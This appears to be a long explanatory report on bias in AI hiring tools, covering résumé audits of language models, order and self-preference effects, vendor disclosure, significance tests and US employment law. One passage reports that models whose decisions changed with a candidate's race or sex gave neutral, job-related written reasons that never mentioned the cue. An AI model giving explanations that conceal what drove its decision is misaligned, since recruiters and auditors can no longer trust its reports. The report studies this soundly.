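Removing names from résumés would not stop a language model from responding to an applicant's group, because other details can still suggest it, just as deleting a column from a firm's own records leaves its proxies in place. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this in Singapore in March 2026. They wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements, then made 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. One version might list Tamil and a classical Indian dance, and another Mandarin and building computers.

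Language models could identify both traits. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores ranged from 0.93 to nearly 1 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for sex. In a more detailed test with Gemini 3 Flash, the languages candidates listed were enough to identify ethnicity but revealed almost nothing about sex. Adding activities raised the score for sex from 0.47 to 0.77, adding volunteering raised it to 0.86, and adding hobbies raised it to 0.98. An employer who deleted the languages would therefore hide much of the information about ethnicity but leave most of that about sex.

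The researchers then had 18 models compare each version with the neutral résumé, showing the pair in both orders, and separately score every résumé. Versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did best, and those suggesting Malay and Indian applicants did worst. In the comparisons, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. In the scoring, men ranked above women within all four ethnic groups.

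Some of these details could be relevant to a job. A robotics club may suggest technical interest, and Mandarin may be useful in Singapore even if an advertisement doesn't require it. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that asked for a particular language, and found that the ranking of groups was similar across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the results show what models can respond to but don't measure how large the gaps would be among real applicants.

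### Why the audits disagree

The American tests mostly favour women, while the Singapore scores favour men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) also found an advantage for men. The study used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. Average estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race varied much more between models.

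However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while a man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate these influences, the researchers swapped names and wording on 300 résumés and tested four models. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models, but in the expert role they raised it in only one. When this effect was clear, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Much, but not all, of the apparent preference for men was therefore a response to descriptions that an employer might reasonably take as evidence of different experience.

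The bias a model shows also depends on the question it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-4, separate questions about hiring, qualifications and pay for the same 120 résumés. Averaged over the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and their qualifications were generally rated higher. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less pay, though the overall gap was small, at under three cents on the dollar. Because the résumés and models were the same for all three questions, this is the clearest evidence that an audit of one outcome may not predict the results for another.

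Yes-or-no answers can also hide differences that show up in scores. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted every version. An audit that collected only yes-or-no answers, like that of Gao and colleagues, could miss a gap that would matter if an employer ranked applicants by score.

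Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes with other Indian surnames. They found no significant overall difference, but individual results varied. One model scored an IT résumé 85 under both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy". After the researchers removed two qualifications, it scored the résumé 55 under the first name and 78 under the second. They picked out such cases after seeing the results, and other cases showed the opposite pattern.

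| Audit | Cue to the group | What the models produced | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no, US entry-level jobs | After 2023, no gap or an advantage for Black and female applicants |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated sex, race and disability | Choice of two, 177 US occupations | Advantage for women and Black candidates, penalty for disabled ones |
| Bone and colleagues | Name and graduation year | Choice of two, US graduate jobs | Penalty for older applicants |
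| Tan and colleagues | Languages, hobbies and activities | Choice of two, or a score, Singapore jobs | Advantage for Chinese and Caucasian applicants; men ahead in scores |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Salary estimate | Advantage for men |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Name or pronouns | Hiring, rating and pay | Women ahead in hiring and ratings, usually behind in pay |
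| Roy and colleagues | Indian surname | Score out of 100 | No clear overall difference |

Differences in the task and in how the model learns a candidate's sex may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Women tend to do well when a model decides whom to hire and the cue to sex is a name or a plain statement. Men tend to do better when the cue includes descriptions or hobbies that resemble qualifications, or when the model sets pay. This pattern is only a rough guide, because the studies used different models, jobs and countries, and no experiment has varied all of these together.

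### The order of candidates and the author of the résumé

Some preferences have nothing to do with a protected trait. Roy and colleagues gave four models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the models were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last.

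Other models behave differently. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models (2026)* reports that many systems do better when the suitable résumé is near the start of the list. An employer therefore cannot correct for order without testing its own model. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries (2026)*, which had models compare summaries instead of résumés, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the model.

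Order effects can change the mix of people selected if an employer lists candidates by surname or time of application and groups differ in either. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results balances out the effect on average, but doubles the number of comparisons. Scoring résumés one at a time avoids comparisons, but Roy and colleagues found that a score that meant "shortlist" for one model could mean "reject" for another. The cut-offs that best matched the models' own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

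Models also favour résumés that they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common and had several models write new versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Human-written résumés were at the greatest disadvantage in business fields such as sales and accounting.

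"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own résumés to human ones but showed no consistent preference for its own over those of other models, so an applicant who used a different AI tool might get much of the same advantage. DeepSeek-V3, however, favoured its own résumés over those of both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. If some groups use AI tools less than others, a preference for AI writing would also lower their selection rates, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

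Two remedies reduced the models' preference for their own writing over human résumés by between 17% and 63%. One was an instruction to ignore who or what wrote the résumé, and the other was a majority vote that included smaller models less able to recognise their own writing.

### Instructions to be fair, and stated reasons

Telling a model not to discriminate can become less effective when the prompt includes realistic hiring details. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions and found almost no racial or gender gap in simple prompts. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With a description from Meta's careers page, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rate rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, despite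 the anti-bias instructions. Across the models and prompts, all clear gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

When the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description, gaps of similar size remained, so that language was not the only cause. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned in a further test that told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested a prompt and then made it more selective could not rely on the earlier result.

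Other prompts meant to improve fairness have also been unreliable. When Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior HR expert with fairness training, every model still gave men higher salary estimates. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither appealing to diversity and fairness nor asking for reasons consistently reduced bias, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. In Singapore, asking for a short explanation slightly widened the average gap between groups, but the effect varied so much between models that it could be chance.

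Models' written reasons seem to be little help in detecting the gaps. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from models with clear racial or gender gaps and found none that mentioned race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cue changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned the cue. The stated reasons sounded neutral and job-related, so a recruiter reading one file at a time could not have told that a different name would have changed the result.

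Keita and colleagues found a different mismatch, between models' explanations and their salary figures. The models described women with more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness, but this mostly followed the wording already in the résumés. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely altered the language of the explanation, even in models where it altered the salary. An auditor who checked only the explanations for stereotyped language could therefore miss the effect on salary.

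### Changing the numbers inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex while the model was running. As a language model processes a résumé, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction that corresponds roughly to race, and they found one for gender in the same way. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint along each direction:

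$$v' = v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

Here *v* is the original list of numbers, *u<sub>d</sub>* is the direction for trait *d*, ⟨*v*, *u<sub>d</sub>*⟩ is the résumé's position along that direction, and *b<sub>d</sub>* is the midpoint. If texts about the two groups averaged 1 and 3 on the race direction, every résumé would get the value 2, and the rest of its numbers would stay nearly the same.

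This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in all the tests, and usually below 1 point, including in realistic prompts where instructions had failed. Unlike deleting names, it also worked when race was apparent only from membership of a college's alumni network, which is a considerable advantage, and it did so even though the researchers had found the directions using other texts. On a standard test of general knowledge, two models lost less than half a point, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points.

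The method removes the influence of a trait only if the developers have looked for it, and Karvonen and Marks tested only two sexes and two racial groups. They did not test age or disability, the traits for which Bone and Wang found that post-training made matters worse. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer has that access with a model it downloads and runs itself, but not with one it uses through a vendor's website.

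## What the employer can and cannot see

Many employers buy screening models from vendors and never learn how the vendors built them. Suppose the freight company had bought a tool to choose its team managers instead of having developers build one from its own files. The vendor's data scientist could explain why Dana Ruiz scored 0.41, but the manager deciding whether to read her file might see only "Possible match" beside her name.

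### From the data scientist to the manager

This table follows an invented tool from the vendor to the manager.

| | What the data scientist knows | What HR receives | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Promoted within two years | "Leadership potential" | "Possible match" |
| People in the data | 30,000 employees of twelve firms, 78% of them men | "Data from leading employers" | Nothing |
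| Weights | Errors on promoted employees count three times | Nothing | Nothing |
| Models rejected | 40, including one with half the gap between men and women and slightly lower accuracy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Results by group | A selection ratio for women in every job, including 0.61 for transport managers | One ratio for all jobs, 0.88 | Nothing |

The new name for the target probably matters most. The model predicts whom twelve other firms would have promoted, but "leadership potential" sounds like a forecast of how well someone will lead, so HR would have no reason to ask how those firms made their decisions. Because the overall ratio is above four-fifths, HR would also have no reason to ask about transport managers, the job it wants to fill.

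A manager may see less detail than the score contains. Pymetrics, which assesses applicants with games, gave each one a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, a score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues report that some clients preferred a traffic-light display or five tiers. With only two categories, a manager cannot distinguish an applicant who scored 0.49 from one who scored 0.05.

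Often no single company can see how the whole hiring system works. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulation on hiring tools that combine parts from several suppliers. One company may supply the program that extracts information from résumés and another the ranking model, while the employer sets the cut-off. Each part can pass its own test and still contribute to a gap between groups of applicants. For example, if the résumé program fails to recognise some foreign degrees, a ranking model that treats everyone with the same recorded degree equally will still rank those applicants lower. Employers often receive only a high-level summary of such a system, and vendors see little of how their tools perform after a customer sets them up.

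Employers can also lose track of choices they made themselves. Pymetrics clients influenced their models mainly by choosing which current employees to use as examples of good candidates. An employer that keeps no record of whom it chose, or why, will struggle to explain its model a few years later.

### What vendors disclose

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what 18 vendors of job applicant assessments had put on their websites by April 2019. The assessments included questionnaires, recorded interviews and games. The researchers read the vendors' reports and watched their webinars, but did not request sales demonstrations.

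Fifteen of the vendors adapted their assessments to the client, and eight built them from data on the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let clients choose the target, such as performance reviews, sales or length of service. Some of the other vendors scored applicants on traits such as "grit" and combined the results into a measure of fit, and others did not specify what they were predicting.

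The websites had much less information on whether the assessments worked. Thirteen of the 18 had nothing on validation, meaning evidence that scores are related to job performance, and two more stated only that the vendor had validated its assessments. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, at least in general terms, but only seven discussed legal compliance or gaps in selection rates for their own products. Three of those seven named the four-fifths rule.

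HireVue and pymetrics gave the fullest accounts of how they reduced bias. They tested a model's selection rates, removed or reduced the influence of features closely correlated with a protected trait, and tested again. Raghavan and colleagues point out that those features may also contain useful information, so removing them can make the ranking within each group less accurate. A client that sees only the final model cannot tell how much accuracy the vendor gave up, or whether another version would have been better.

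These findings are now old and cover only public websites, and vendors may have told clients more in private. Even published test results can mislead, depending on how a vendor presents them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*, critics accused HireVue of mischaracterising the results of an audit of its products in 2021.

Some vendors now publish more. Workday, a large maker of HR software, has released *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, a summary of bias tests on a tool for reviewing candidates. The company reports that testing ended on 20 March 2026 and used data from September 2025 to February 2026. It also warns that results may differ with the job requirements, the candidates, the configuration and how people review the output. A customer therefore still has to check its own results.

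Workday also gives its customers fact sheets, which its *Putting Trust First* describes as covering model inputs, design limits and intended uses. A list of inputs helps an employer look for proxies, but it is less useful for predicting who will be selected, because that also depends on the target. A Workday datasheet for buyers (2026) says HiredScore AI is designed to help ensure equitable treatment regardless of a candidate's race, ethnicity or gender, but a buyer cannot check that aim by reading the datasheet.

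PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* explains more about how a score is produced. PageUp, which sells recruitment software, uses a language model to identify the skills in a job description and a résumé. A fixed formula then calculates the match, which places the candidate in one of five categories from "Excellent Match" to "Not a Match". An employer can conclude that the formula did not learn from anyone's past hiring decisions. But the language model might recognise a skill more readily in one person's wording than in another's, and the formula would repeat that error consistently.

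The most systematic recent evidence on what vendors disclose concerns AI sold to US state and local governments. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 fact sheets in which vendors answered the same 23 questions, and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used the sheets. The products ranged from chatbots to permit review tools, so the results apply to hiring tools only by analogy.

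The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing with no description of the test.

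Kuehnert and colleagues give reasons for this other than simple reluctance. The fact sheets are voluntary, and many are in a public registry where competitors and potential customers can read them, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. Vendors also worried about legal risk and how readers would interpret the answers. Some government staff still found the sheets useful as a basis for follow-up questions. An employer could use a vendor's summary in the same way, and may get better answers in private than the vendor would publish.

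Large recruitment companies also disclose figures that show the size of their business but not what their models predict. For example, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cites the job site SEEK's report of more than 60 million candidate profiles and 750 million daily data points. The review also describes a more useful record, which the UK Department for Education published about a tool that checks apprenticeship advertisements. The record lists the tool's 11 checks, how the department measures errors in each, and when a person takes over. That tool does not judge candidates, but a vendor could document a screening model in similar detail.

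### Accident, knowledge and intent

A preference for one group can enter a model without anybody intending or noticing it. The freight company's penalty for part-time work arose this way. The gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found in individual pymetrics jobs may be a larger example, since the company had tried to prevent them. For eight architecture and engineering positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.65. The company's researchers had published only combined results for all jobs, which showed no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates how combined results can hide such gaps. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average.

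In other cases a vendor might know about a gap when its customer does not. The vendor in the invented example had calculated the ratio of 0.61 for transport managers but gave HR only the overall figure. It also knew of a model with half the gap. It is hard to establish how often real vendors do this, because the evidence would be in private test results. The customer and the vendor may also each hold different relevant records. Workday's customers own their applicant data, but a US court let Workday withhold its internal bias tests from people suing it, in a ruling that does not reveal what the tests found (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

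Vendor contracts can limit what an employer can find out about an algorithm. JD Supra's *Employment Law Update* says that AI vendors' contracts typically restrict audits of their algorithms. It also cites industry figures showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and only 17% guarantee that their products comply with regulations. These figures cover AI vendors in general, but an employer can check its own contract for the same terms.

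Finally, someone could choose the target or the data to get a particular result. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that wants a "bad track record" for minority workers. For a time it deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants, then trains a model on their performance. The model predicts that minority applicants will do worse, even if minority and white applicants are equally productive overall. This reverses the pattern Rambachan and Roth described, in which a higher bar for a group makes the people hired from it look unusually good.

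The data alone would not prove intent. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and, among female applicants, hires only those who interview badly. A developer who later trained a model on that manager's hires would get the same kind of distorted record without knowing it. To tell whether the distortion was deliberate, an investigator would need evidence of why the firm hired those people and who decided to use them as training data.

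There seems to be no documented case of an employer deliberately distorting a trained model's target or data to exclude a group. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had not itself sued an employer over its use of AI. The closest known case concerned a written rule. The EEOC alleged in 2022 that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000. The lack of a documented case involving a trained model is weak evidence that no employer has deliberately distorted one, since few outsiders see the training files. Still, the documented examples of skewed models, such as Amazon's, look like accidents.

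### Whether models make discrimination easier to prove

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. People who make hiring decisions may lie about their reasons or not know them, and statistics are often little help. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and 20 qualifications might have mattered, there are too few similar candidates to compare. But a model's developers have to specify a target, inputs and a training sample, and the firm can store all of these.

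With those records, an investigator can test the firm's explanation of its model. Suppose a firm trained its model to predict punctuality and says it values punctuality above everything else. If years of appraisals and promotions show that it cared much more about sales, the explanation looks like an excuse. The investigator can also train models on other targets the firm had on file and see how large the gap between groups would have been. Comparing the training sample with all past applicants and employees could expose a firm that had chosen a sample that made one group look bad.

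Someone might instead have tampered with the training program. The investigator can check for this by training a new model from the same target, inputs and records. If the new model is much more accurate, the firm either did poor work or interfered with the result. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest testing the program on made-up data in which, say, Black applicants are more productive than white ones. If it still produces a model that strongly favours white applicants, something in the program is overriding the data.

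These tests do not catch everything. Two models trained without tampering can select different people, so investigators have to compare the models' accuracy rather than the names they select. Retraining also repeats any bias in the labels, so an investigator who retrained the freight company's model would get the same penalty for part-time work and find no sign of tampering. Anyone challenging that model would have to object to the target it was trained to predict.

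The argument also depends on firms keeping their records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to keep training data and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Developers of hiring models can save a copy of everything each time they retrain. The approach works less well for general-purpose language models, because an employer that uses one to score résumés has no training sample of its own to hand over, and the company that sold the tool may not have one either. An investigator could still change a detail in a résumé and see whether the score changes.

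### What an employer's own results show

An employer does not need the vendor's permission to count whom it selects. The difficulty is deciding whether a gap could be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test, which for men and women is

$$z=\frac{s_m-s_w}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}}$$

Here *s<sub>m</sub>* and *s<sub>w</sub>* are the selection rates for men and women, *n<sub>m</sub>* and *n<sub>w</sub>* are the numbers of men and women, and *p̂* is the overall selection rate. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if men and women had the same prospects. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.

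The managers in the company with line and support jobs promoted 19.2% of 1,000 men and 12.8% of 1,000 women. The combined rate is 16%, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.16\times0.84\times\left(\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)}\approx 0.0164$$

The gap of 0.064 is 3.9 times as large. The same rates in a smaller company are much weaker evidence.

| | Men and women considered | Selection ratio for women | Gap in standard errors | How often chance would produce a gap this large |
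|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with line and support jobs | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.67 | 3.9 | About 1 time in 10,000 |
| Same promotion rates, smaller company | 100 and 100 | 0.67 | 1.2 | About 1 time in 5 |
| Freight company's shortlist | 120 and 80 | 0.50 | 1.4 | About 1 time in 7 |

The freight company has the worst ratio, but chance could easily explain it. That doesn't show the model is fair, because a small company would usually get an inconclusive result even if its process were as uneven as the large company's. If the true rates were 19.2% and 12.8%, a company would need about 515 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The freight company could combine several years of results. Two years with the same figures would give a gap of 2.0 standard errors, but many employees would be candidates in both years, so the second year would add less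 evidence than the calculation assumes.

Combining figures from different jobs can also hide gaps, as in the warehouse and finance example, or create a gap that exists in no single job if women mostly apply for jobs with fewer places per applicant. An employer should therefore look at each job first, and at each stage within it. If women are 40% of applicants, 25% of those the model recommends and 25% of those hired, the gap arose when the model made its recommendations.

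To do any of this, the employer has to know who belongs to which group. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Employers can collect this information for checks without giving it to the model, as the US Army did. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a US think tank, recommends estimating group membership from other data where the information is limited. Such estimates can be useful for comparing groups even if they are wrong for some individuals.

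Some employers may not realise that there is a decision to check. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) highlights a related finding, that many employers don't acknowledge they are making automated decisions. An employer that thinks of a score as advice is unlikely to count the people it excludes.

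### What each check would miss

An employer can count the tool's results, run a paired-résumé test on it, or ask the vendor for its training documents. If the company with line and support jobs had bought the copying model from a vendor, it would get quite different impressions of the model from these checks.

| Check | What the company would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates by sex | The model selects 22.4% of men and 9.6% of women, a gap of 7.8 standard errors | The cause of the gap |
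| Paired test that changes only the candidate's sex | No difference in scores | The preference for line jobs, which men hold more often |
| Request for training documents | The target is past promotion, and job type is an input | The size of the gap among current employees, and whether the old managers were right to prefer line staff |

The paired test would be the most misleading on its own, because the model passes it perfectly. The company could improve the test by also changing the job type. A ready employee's score would then rise from 0.20 in a support job to 0.60 in a line job. But someone would first have to suspect that job type matters. Selection rates broken down by job would give them a reason to, as would the list of inputs.

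With a language model, the paired test may be the most revealing check, because it catches decisions that change with the name even when those changes cancel out in the selection rates. Many of Llama-3.1-8B's did. The test also doesn't require many real candidates. The freight company promotes five people at a time, but it could score a thousand pairs of invented files in an afternoon if the vendor allows it.

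An employer can't test some hiring tools by changing a name or hobby on an application. Pymetrics, for example, had applicants play games, and a record of how someone plays contains no such details. An employer using a tool like this would have to rely on selection rates and on what the vendor discloses.

Of these checks, only documents can show what the model learned to predict. They are also the easiest for a vendor to make vague, so the employer needs to ask specifically which recorded outcome served as the target, whose records the developers used, how they weighted errors, which alternatives they rejected and why, and what the selection rates were for each group in each job. Even "We don't know" is a useful answer. Complete documents still leave out what the vendor never learned, such as how a component it bought from another company works, and they describe earlier candidates, who may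 differ from the employer's.

The freight company has too few promotions to learn much from its selection rates, so it would do better to start with the other checks. If it changed the twelve part-time months in Dana Ruiz's file to zero, it would discover the penalty that kept her off the shortlist. If it asked for the target, it would learn that the penalty came from promotion decisions at twelve other firms. It would then have to find out whether part-time work has anything to do with managing a team, which it cannot learn from the vendor's files or its own selection rates.

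## What the law asks of the target, the vendor and the employer

In the United States, a lawsuit could force the freight company to show what part-time work has to do with managing a team. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. Workers can bring two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means the employer intentionally treated someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage without good enough reason, whether or not the employer intended it. The penalty for part-time work would fall under disparate impact, since nobody chose it.

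In an impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with a smaller gap.

### Justifying the target

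Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, cites Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who argue that the employer's defence depends on whether the target, the trait a model looks for, matters enough to the job. The parties end up arguing about the target because a trained model always predicts something, and so might seem to pass the job-related test automatically.

The main US rules on this question are the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. They contain the four-fifths rule and cover both hiring and promotion. An employer whose selection procedure produces a substantial gap between groups should validate the procedure, for example by showing that its scores correlate with a measure of job performance. That measure should represent important work behaviour or results, and the employer should consider whether it is biased.

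The guidelines let an employer use measures such as production rate, error rate, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it can show that the measure matters in its workplace. Past promotion is not among the examples, and it fits the general rule badly because it is something the employer did, not the employee. The examples do include lateness and length of service, despite their problems as targets.

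The Supreme Court considered a weak target in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill used general ability tests to decide who could enter its better-paid lines of work, and Black employees sued. Shortly before the trial, the company hired a psychologist to check the tests against the performance of 105 current employees. Supervisors compared the employees in pairs and chose the one who did the better job, but their instructions did not define "better".

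The Court found that nobody could tell which standards the supervisors had applied, or whether they had all applied the same ones. It also objected that the study mostly covered experienced white workers near the top of their lines, while the company gave the tests to younger, less experienced applicants, many of whom were not white, and that a test might predict the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others.

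A model trained on vague ratings, such as the retail chain's ratings of potential, has the same weakness even if it predicts those ratings accurately. *Albemarle* does not rule out ratings altogether, and the guidelines allow a standardised rating of overall performance if a study of the job supports it.

An employer also cannot rely on a later stage of selection to make up for a biased screener. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this did not defeat a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test. If the freight company's model wrongly excluded women from the shortlist, its panel could not fix the legal problem by choosing more women from those left.

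None of these rules requires an employer to publish its target. The employer has to defend the target only if there is a gap and someone challenges it.

### Changing the weights after seeing the results

The best-known dispute about weights began in 2003, when New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. The city's union contract required the written exam to count for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white firefighters passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic firefighters. The city had eight lieutenant vacancies, and all ten people eligible to fill them were white.

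The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). According to Bent, the Court held that discarding the results because of their racial impact was itself disparate treatment. An employer can take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

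According to testimony in the case, weighting the written part at 30% and the oral part at 70% would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Changing the weights can change the ranking. If one firefighter scores 68 on the written part and 90 on the oral part, and another scores 90 and 72, the first ranks higher under these weights, with 83.4 to the second's 77.4. If the written part instead counts for 60% and the oral part for 40%, the second ranks higher, with 82.8 to the first's 76.8.

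| Written / oral weights | First firefighter | Second firefighter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 76.8 | 82.8 |
| 45 / 55 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| 30 / 70 | 83.4 | 77.4 |

The majority in *Ricci* rejected the alternative weights as a defence. The city had produced no evidence that its own weights were arbitrary or that 30/70 would identify good officers equally well. The majority also said that changing the weights at that point could have violated the ban on altering test scores because of race.

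The original weights could still be challenged. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, had the highest oral score of the 77 candidates for lieutenant but came 24th overall. He sued the city, arguing that the heavy weight on the written part was unjustified, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that *Ricci* did not block his claim. For an employer with several possible targets, the lesson is to collect evidence for the weights before anyone knows who will benefit.

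### Training with race or sex in view

Developers often need to know each person's race or sex to reduce a gap between groups in a model's selections. US law makes it risky to use this information, and the level of risk depends on the stage at which developers use it.

In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on "employment related tests", or setting different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Bent gives the example of an invented city where a written exam predicts success well only for white firefighters, and a field test predicts it well only for the others. The city would break the law if it counted the written exam for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of anyone else's, even though it would have a good statistical reason to do so.

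One argument for treating race-aware training as ordinary design is that every model reflects choices about data, targets and weights, and no applicant has a right to the particular model that would have favoured them. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that developers should remove bias from models, and that some ways of doing so are not discrimination and need no special justification. *Ricci* offers some support, because the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A disparate impact case may also depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and finding one requires comparing results by group.

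Bent reports growing agreement among machine-learning researchers that hiding a trait is a poor way to achieve fair results, and that using it to set a constraint during training works better. The model for line and support jobs, which never received a sex column, shows how hiding a trait can fail.

The opposing argument is that an employer who changes a model to select more people of one race is deciding based on race, regardless of the math. The white firefighters in New Haven could have made the same argument against reweighting the exam. Bent concludes that race-aware methods need the justifications that courts require for affirmative action. Under older Supreme Court decisions, these include a clear imbalance in the workforce and a plan that does not unnecessarily harm other employees. A man who lost a promotion to such an adjustment could sue on the same terms as a woman, because the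 Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard.

A method's legal risk depends largely on whether it would give different scores to two people with identical files. The methods tried earlier on the company with line and support jobs can be sorted this way, but the law is unsettled, so the risk assessments are judgements.

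| Method | Where sex enters | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count selections by sex | After scoring | Low; the guidelines expect it |
| Compare several finished models and use the one with the smaller gap | Choice of model | Disputed; lower before anyone has been scored |
| Reweigh the training records but keep sex out of the screener | Training | Disputed |
| Reweigh the records and give the screener a sex column | Each person's score | High |
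| Break ties in favour of women | Selection | High |
| Rank line and support staff on separate lists | Nowhere directly | Depends on the reason for the lists |

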